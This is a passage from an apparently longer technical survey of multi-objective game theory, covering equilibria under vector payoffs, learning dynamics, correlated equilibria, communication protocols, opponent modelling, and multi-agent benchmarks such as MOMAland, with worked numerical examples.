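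Ismaili also calculated the average number of equilibria in random games. If each of n players always has β undominated responses, there are βⁿ equilibria in single actions on average. Five players with two such responses each have 32 equilibria on average, and the number is between 16 and 48 with a probability of at least 7/8. If each player has four actions, 32 equilibria are only 3% of the possible combinations, but that still leaves many to choose from. With one objective, β is usually 1, so there is one equilibrium on average.

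Rigby accepted that vector payoffs wouldn't give a clear-cut solution, because using them means some questions about how to build the game are still open. But he argued that the equilibria limit the range over which anyone has to compare weights, and would have helped his group ask more precise questions about the exchange rate. In the convoy game, the defender's equilibrium mix depends only on the convoy's weights, so the staff should study how the enemy values trucks and hours before arguing about their own values. Even rough estimates can narrow the equilibria a lot. If both sides' weights on delay are between 0.4 and 0.6, both probabilities are between 0.44 and 0.56, and the equilibria shrink from 36% of all strategy pairs to 1.4%.

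A large set of equilibria can also be useful without any weights. In every equilibrium of the convoy game, the average delay is between 0.8 and 2.6 hours and the average loss is between 0.8 and 2.6 trucks. A commander who can accept averages of 2.6 hours and 2.6 trucks doesn't need to know the exchange rate between delay and losses. Ismaili uses Pareto-Nash equilibria in a similar way, to bound how inefficient selfish play can be in each objective.

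Rigby's reply is convincing if utility is roughly linear. In the commuting game, it reduces the problem to whether each traveller's value of time is below 0.25, above 0.75 or in between. It helps less with non-linear utility. A commuter who minimises the larger of average cost and average time takes the taxi with probability 5/7 when the other takes the train. This choice is optimal under some weights, but so are the taxi, the train and every other mix of them, so knowing the weights wouldn't lead her to 5/7.

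## Whether learning players reach a stable outcome

Players who don't start at an equilibrium may never reach one, even though no player would want to leave it once there. Researchers study this by having simulated players repeat a game thousands of times and adjust their strategies to the payoffs they receive. Most of these tests have two players, X and Y, who receive the same payoff vector and apply their utility functions to its average, as under SER. X's utility is the sum of the squares of the average vector's components and Y's is their product, so X wants the components to be unequal and Y wants them to be equal.

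Rădulescu and colleagues ran such tests on three games. One was their three-action game with payoffs from (4, 0) to (0, 4), which has no SER equilibrium. Another was the same game without the middle action, which has none either. The third was their game with payoffs of (4, 1) if both players choose left, (3, 2) if both choose middle and (1, 3) if both choose right. The players learned as follows:

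1. Each player keeps an estimated payoff vector **Q**(a) for each action a. After playing a and receiving **p**, the player adds 0.05 × (**p** − **Q**(a)) to the estimate.
2. The player then calculates which mixed strategy has the highest utility, if the estimates are right.
3. The player uses this strategy, but sometimes picks an action at random. The probability of doing so starts at 10% and shrinks by a thousandth of its value each round.

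Each test had 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. In the two games without an equilibrium, the players never settled. X moved towards an extreme, Y compensated, and X moved again. In the third game, the players ended up choosing the same action about 95% of the time, with both choosing right the rarest of these outcomes. Only both choosing middle is an exact SER equilibrium, but Y could gain at most about 4% by switching away from either of the other matching outcomes. Learners can evidently settle on an outcome that isn't an exact equilibrium if switching would gain them little.

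### Following a shared signal

Players can coordinate through a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and no player gains by disobeying. Under ESR, the correlated equilibria are those of the trade-off game, so at least one always exists, and linear programming can find one quickly.

Under SER, players may judge each signal separately or average over all of them. A player i who judges a recommendation a separately obeys if, for every other action b,

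uᵢ(E[**p**ᵢ(a, others) | a]) ≥ uᵢ(E[**p**ᵢ(b, others) | a]).

A player who averages over all signals obeys if, for every rule δ that replaces recommended actions with others,

uᵢ(E[**p**ᵢ(a, others)]) ≥ uᵢ(E[**p**ᵢ(δ(a), others)]).

Judging each signal separately makes sense if a signal lasts several rounds, as when an electricity price holds for an hour while households decide every ten minutes whether to run an appliance. Averaging suits signals that change every round.

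In the three-action game, the mediator always recommended middle to Y, and recommended left to X three quarters of the time and right otherwise. The players followed these recommendations for 500 rounds and then chose freely. When they judged each recommendation separately, they returned to following them. When they averaged over all recommendations, they drifted away from them, because X can raise its utility from 8.5 to 10 by always choosing left.

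The recommendations are less stable than the test suggests, because Rădulescu and colleagues compare each recommended action only with other single actions. Y gets an average of (2.5, 1.5) from middle and (1.5, 2.5) from right, both worth 3.75, but an even mix of the two gives (2, 2), which is worth 4. The learners could have chosen this mix and probably missed it because they explored too little. Y makes only about 100 random choices in the 9,500 free rounds, so it tries right about 33 times. If its estimate for right starts at zero, those tries raise it to only about 82% of the true value, which is too low to make mixing look worthwhile.

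The mediator can solve this problem by recommending left and right to X equally often. Y then averages (2, 2) by playing middle, which is the best average it can get in this game. X gets 10 by following either recommendation and can't do better. So players who judge each signal separately can have a correlated equilibrium in a game without a Nash equilibrium.

In the two-action game, the mediator recommended all four action combinations equally often. When the players judged each signal separately, their choices stayed close to these frequencies. This is only weak evidence that they followed the recommendations, because Y could ignore the signal and choose each action at random half the time, which would produce the same frequencies and raise Y's utility from 3 to 4.

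In the third game, the mediator recommended left to both players half the time and middle to both otherwise. The players obeyed under both ways of judging. X's utility averaged 14.99 and Y's 5, compared with 13.98 and 4.38 without a mediator. Averaging over signals makes obedience more stable in this game. If Y judges the recommendation "left" separately, Y can gain a little by sometimes choosing middle. Averaged over both signals, however, obeying gives Y (3.5, 1.5), worth 5.25, and the same deviation lowers Y's utility to about 5.15, because Y already gets enough of the second objective when the mediator recommends middle.

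### Replying to past behaviour

In fictitious play, each player takes the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as the opponent's mixed strategy. If Y has chosen left in 30 of 100 rounds, X assumes that Y chooses left with probability 0.3. X then works out the best strategy in reply, draws an action from it and updates the count after the round.

Röpke and colleagues adapted this method to multi-objective games. Under SER, the best reply may be a mixed strategy, as for the athlete in the shared gym, so the player may have to search all mixed strategies instead of comparing single actions. The method needs little memory because it stores only one count for each of the opponent's actions.

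The tests used two continuous games converted into multi-objective ones, with 1,000 trials of 200 rounds each. In the game where players choose numbers between −1 and 1, the strategies were close to the equilibrium after about 100 rounds. In the price game, with prices from 1 to 30, the firms changed their strategies erratically at first, but after about 150 rounds they consistently played one of the two equilibria. Chance events in the early rounds largely determined which equilibrium they played.

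Both games have an equilibrium, so the tests don't show what fictitious play does without one. We can get an idea from the matching-pennies game in which both players' utility is the sum of squares. Its best replies are the same single actions as in the trade-off game, where the two utilities always add up to 5. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in two-player games with a constant total utility. Both players' frequencies of A therefore approach ½ in the sum-of-squares game too. These steady frequencies don't prove that the players have found an equilibrium, because the even mix isn't an SER equilibrium there and both players keep switching between A and B.

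### Announcing a move in advance

Players can also coordinate without a mediator if they tell each other what they are going to do. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, tested this with players who take turns as leader and follower. They compared players who don't communicate with four protocols:

- Cooperative action communication: the leader announces its next action, and the follower adjusts its strategy before replying. Each player uses the same strategy in both roles.
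- Self-interested action communication: each player learns one strategy for leading and a separate reply to every possible announcement.
- Cooperative policy communication: the leader announces its current mixed strategy instead of a single action.
- Hierarchical communication: the leader also learns whether to announce anything, using one of the other three protocols when it does.

All players learned by gradually shifting probability towards actions that raised their utility. There were five games, with 100 trials of 5,000 rounds each. Two were the games without an equilibrium, and a third was the three-action game without right, which has one equilibrium, at (3, 1). The other two had several equilibria. The smaller of them had these payoffs:

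| | Y: left | Y: middle |
|---|---|---|
| **X: left** | (4, 1) | (1, 1.5) |
| **X: middle** | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |

X prefers the equilibrium where both choose left, with utilities of 17 for X and 4 for Y. Y prefers the one where both choose middle, with 13 for X and 6 for Y.

Without communication, the players usually ended up at middle. At first, both choose almost at random, so X's average payoff is (2.5, 1.25) from left and (3, 1.5) from middle. Middle looks better in both objectives, and X switches to it before learning how good left would be if Y also chose it. Cooperative announcements of actions sped up learning and led to left more often, because Y can shift towards left after hearing "left".

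In the games without an equilibrium, utility averaged over the 100 trials became stable even without communication. But the players were still cycling, which the average doesn't show because different trials were at different points in the cycle.

Under the self-interested protocol, the players learned to alternate between the two equilibria in the table. X announced left when it led, Y announced middle when it led, and the follower matched the announced action. Their average payoff was (3.5, 1.5), worth 14.5 to X and 5.25 to Y. Röpke and colleagues call this a cyclic Nash equilibrium, a repeating sequence of strategies from which no player gains by switching to another sequence. The learning rule calculated utility separately for each role and announcement, so the players weren't aiming for the best average over the whole cycle. In this game, the cycle is also stable for players who average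 over all rounds.

A cycle can be better for SER players than any fixed pair of mixed strategies. Suppose two players get (10, 2) if both choose A, (2, 10) if both choose B and (0, 0) otherwise, and both have the product as their utility function. If they alternate between A and B together, they average (6, 6), which gives each a utility of 36. If they always choose A, their utility is 20. If each mixes evenly and independently, they choose different actions half the time, so they average (3, 3), for a utility of 9. No independent mix gives more than 20, because mixing to balance the objectives also produces rounds where the players choose different actions and get zero. The cycle avoids those rounds as long as the players stay in step, but if one falls a step behind, their actions never match and both get zero every round.

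When leaders could choose whether to communicate, some pairs used silence as a signal. One player always announced its action and the other never did, and this was enough for the pair to coordinate a cycle. In other trials, the players stuck to whichever method had first led them to an equilibrium, even if alternating would have been better.

### Predicting how the opponent will learn

A player who can't communicate can try to work out what the opponent will do. In *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2020), some players estimate the opponent's current strategy from 100 observed actions. Others also predict how that strategy will change, including how it will respond to their own. Player X then maximises

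u₁( Σ π₁(a) π₂′(b) **Q**(a, b) ),

where the sum is over all pairs of actions, π₁ is X's strategy and π₂′ is the strategy that X expects Y to have after its next learning steps.

X doesn't know Y's utility function, so it can't calculate which changes would benefit Y. Instead, it fits a Gaussian process to up to 50 recent changes in Y's strategy. This requires no assumption about what Y wants, but X can predict well only if Y's future changes resemble its past ones.

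The researchers tested five games, three of which they treated as having equilibria, with 30 trials of 3,000 learning episodes each. In an idealised version, both players knew each other's utility functions and strategies. They reached an equilibrium at least about 98% of the time in those three games, and avoided the outcome where both choose right. In the two-action game without an equilibrium, they cycled through all the combinations. Looking further ahead brought both players closer to choosing each action half the time, with less variation. Choosing each action half the time isn't an SER equilibrium, because X would still gain by always choosing the same action.

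In the more realistic version, players saw only each other's actions and payoffs. When both modelled their opponent, they were more likely to reach an equilibrium, and a better one. When only one did, the equilibrium it preferred became more likely. In games without an equilibrium, predicting the opponent's learning still led to outcomes that Rădulescu and colleagues describe as approximating one.

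### Learning with the wrong weights on purpose

Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games*, show that a player can also influence an opponent by learning with weights that differ from its true ones. By Shapley's theorem, different weights can lead to different equilibria. Their test uses a version of a classic game in which two people want to go to a concert together, but X prefers Bach and Y prefers Stravinsky. Both receive the same vector of four payoffs:

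| | Y: Bach | Y: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **X: Bach** | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| **X: Stravinsky** | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1) |

X cares equally about the first two objectives, and Y cares equally about the last two. If each player's utility is the sum of the objectives they care about, going to Bach together is worth 2 to X and 1 to Y, going to Stravinsky together is worth 1 to X and 2 to Y, and going to different concerts is worth 0 to both. Both joint outings are then equilibria.

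Suppose X learns with weights of (½, ½, −½, −½), as if it disliked the objectives that Y values. Attending Bach together counts as 0.5, attending Stravinsky together as −0.5, and attending separate concerts as 0. With these weights, Bach is better for X whatever Y does, so X learns to always choose it. If Y learns from its own payoffs, it finds that attending Stravinsky alone is worth nothing and joins X at Bach.

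X doesn't have to know in advance which weights will work. It uses a two-level method:

1. At the start of each block of 500 rounds, X draws one of three weight vectors: its true weights, equal weights on all four objectives, or the vector with negative weights.
2. During the block, X learns which actions do well under the chosen weights. It keeps a separate strategy for each weight vector and returns to it when it draws that vector again.
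3. After the block, X scores its average payoff with its true weights and makes successful weight vectors more likely in future.

There were 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each. When both players used a standard learning algorithm with their true weights, 53% of runs ended at Bach and 47% at Stravinsky. When X used the two-level method, 82% ended at Bach, 9% at Stravinsky and 9% at neither. X's utility rose proportionally less than the share of runs ending at Bach. If we value each run by its final outcome and count "neither" as 0, X's average utility rises from 1.53 to 1.73, or about 13%.

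Asadollahi and colleagues assume that opponents respond to their own payoffs and aren't trying to harm X. Changing weights can't improve X's worst case against an adversary, and if Y always goes to Stravinsky, X earns nothing by insisting on Bach. The tests also didn't pair two players who both use the method. Two such players might each insist on a different concert, at least until the low payoffs made them change weights.

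The paper proves bounds on regret, the shortfall compared with the best fixed choices in hindsight. These bounds don't guarantee that X can steer Y, because they take Y's actual behaviour as given, while the method works by changing that behaviour. The combined bound also grows like T/√L for T rounds in blocks of L, so it guarantees that average regret vanishes only if the blocks get longer over time.

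### From two players to thousands

Researchers who want to test larger groups can use MOMAland, a benchmark collection by Felten and colleagues. It has more than ten simulated tasks, many of which allow any number of players. They include board games, drones that must surround a target without getting too close to each other, and a beach where tourists care about crowding and the mix of visitors.

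In the beach test, 50 or 100 tourists learned independently which of five sections to use, with the two objectives weighted equally. They did better when everyone received the score for the whole beach than when each received only the score for their own section. But their average score was higher during early exploration than later, so learning led them away from a better arrangement.

Thousands of independent learners can reach a stable outcome, but how good it is depends on the weights they give their objectives. In a traffic test, 4,200 drivers chose among three routes based on travel time and a toll that reflected the congestion they caused. When they cared only about time, they all took the same route and travel time averaged 18. When the toll had at least half the weight, they split between the other two routes and the average fell to 15.

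All the players in these two tests had linear utility functions, so the tests avoid the main difficulty in the two-player experiments, which is that a game may have no equilibrium when utility is non-linear.

Results from a single two-player game can disprove a general claim, such as that learners always settle down or that the best stable behaviour is always a fixed mix. The percentages reported in the two-player experiments are much less likely to carry over to other settings, because most of the experiments use the same two utility functions, give both players the same payoff vector and have no randomness in the payoffs. The percentages also depend on the learning rate. Röpke and colleagues found that without communication, faster learning led more often to an equilibrium that was worse for both players.

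Some of the methods also become harder to use with more players. A player who keeps a payoff estimate for every combination of actions needs nine estimates in a game with two players and three actions each, but 59,049 with ten players. Cycles are harder to maintain because every player must stay in step. However, one driver among 4,200 hardly affects anyone else's payoffs, so that driver's change of route is unlikely to provoke the countermoves that keep X and Y from settling. Many drivers reacting to the same traffic jam at once can still swing back and forth between routes.
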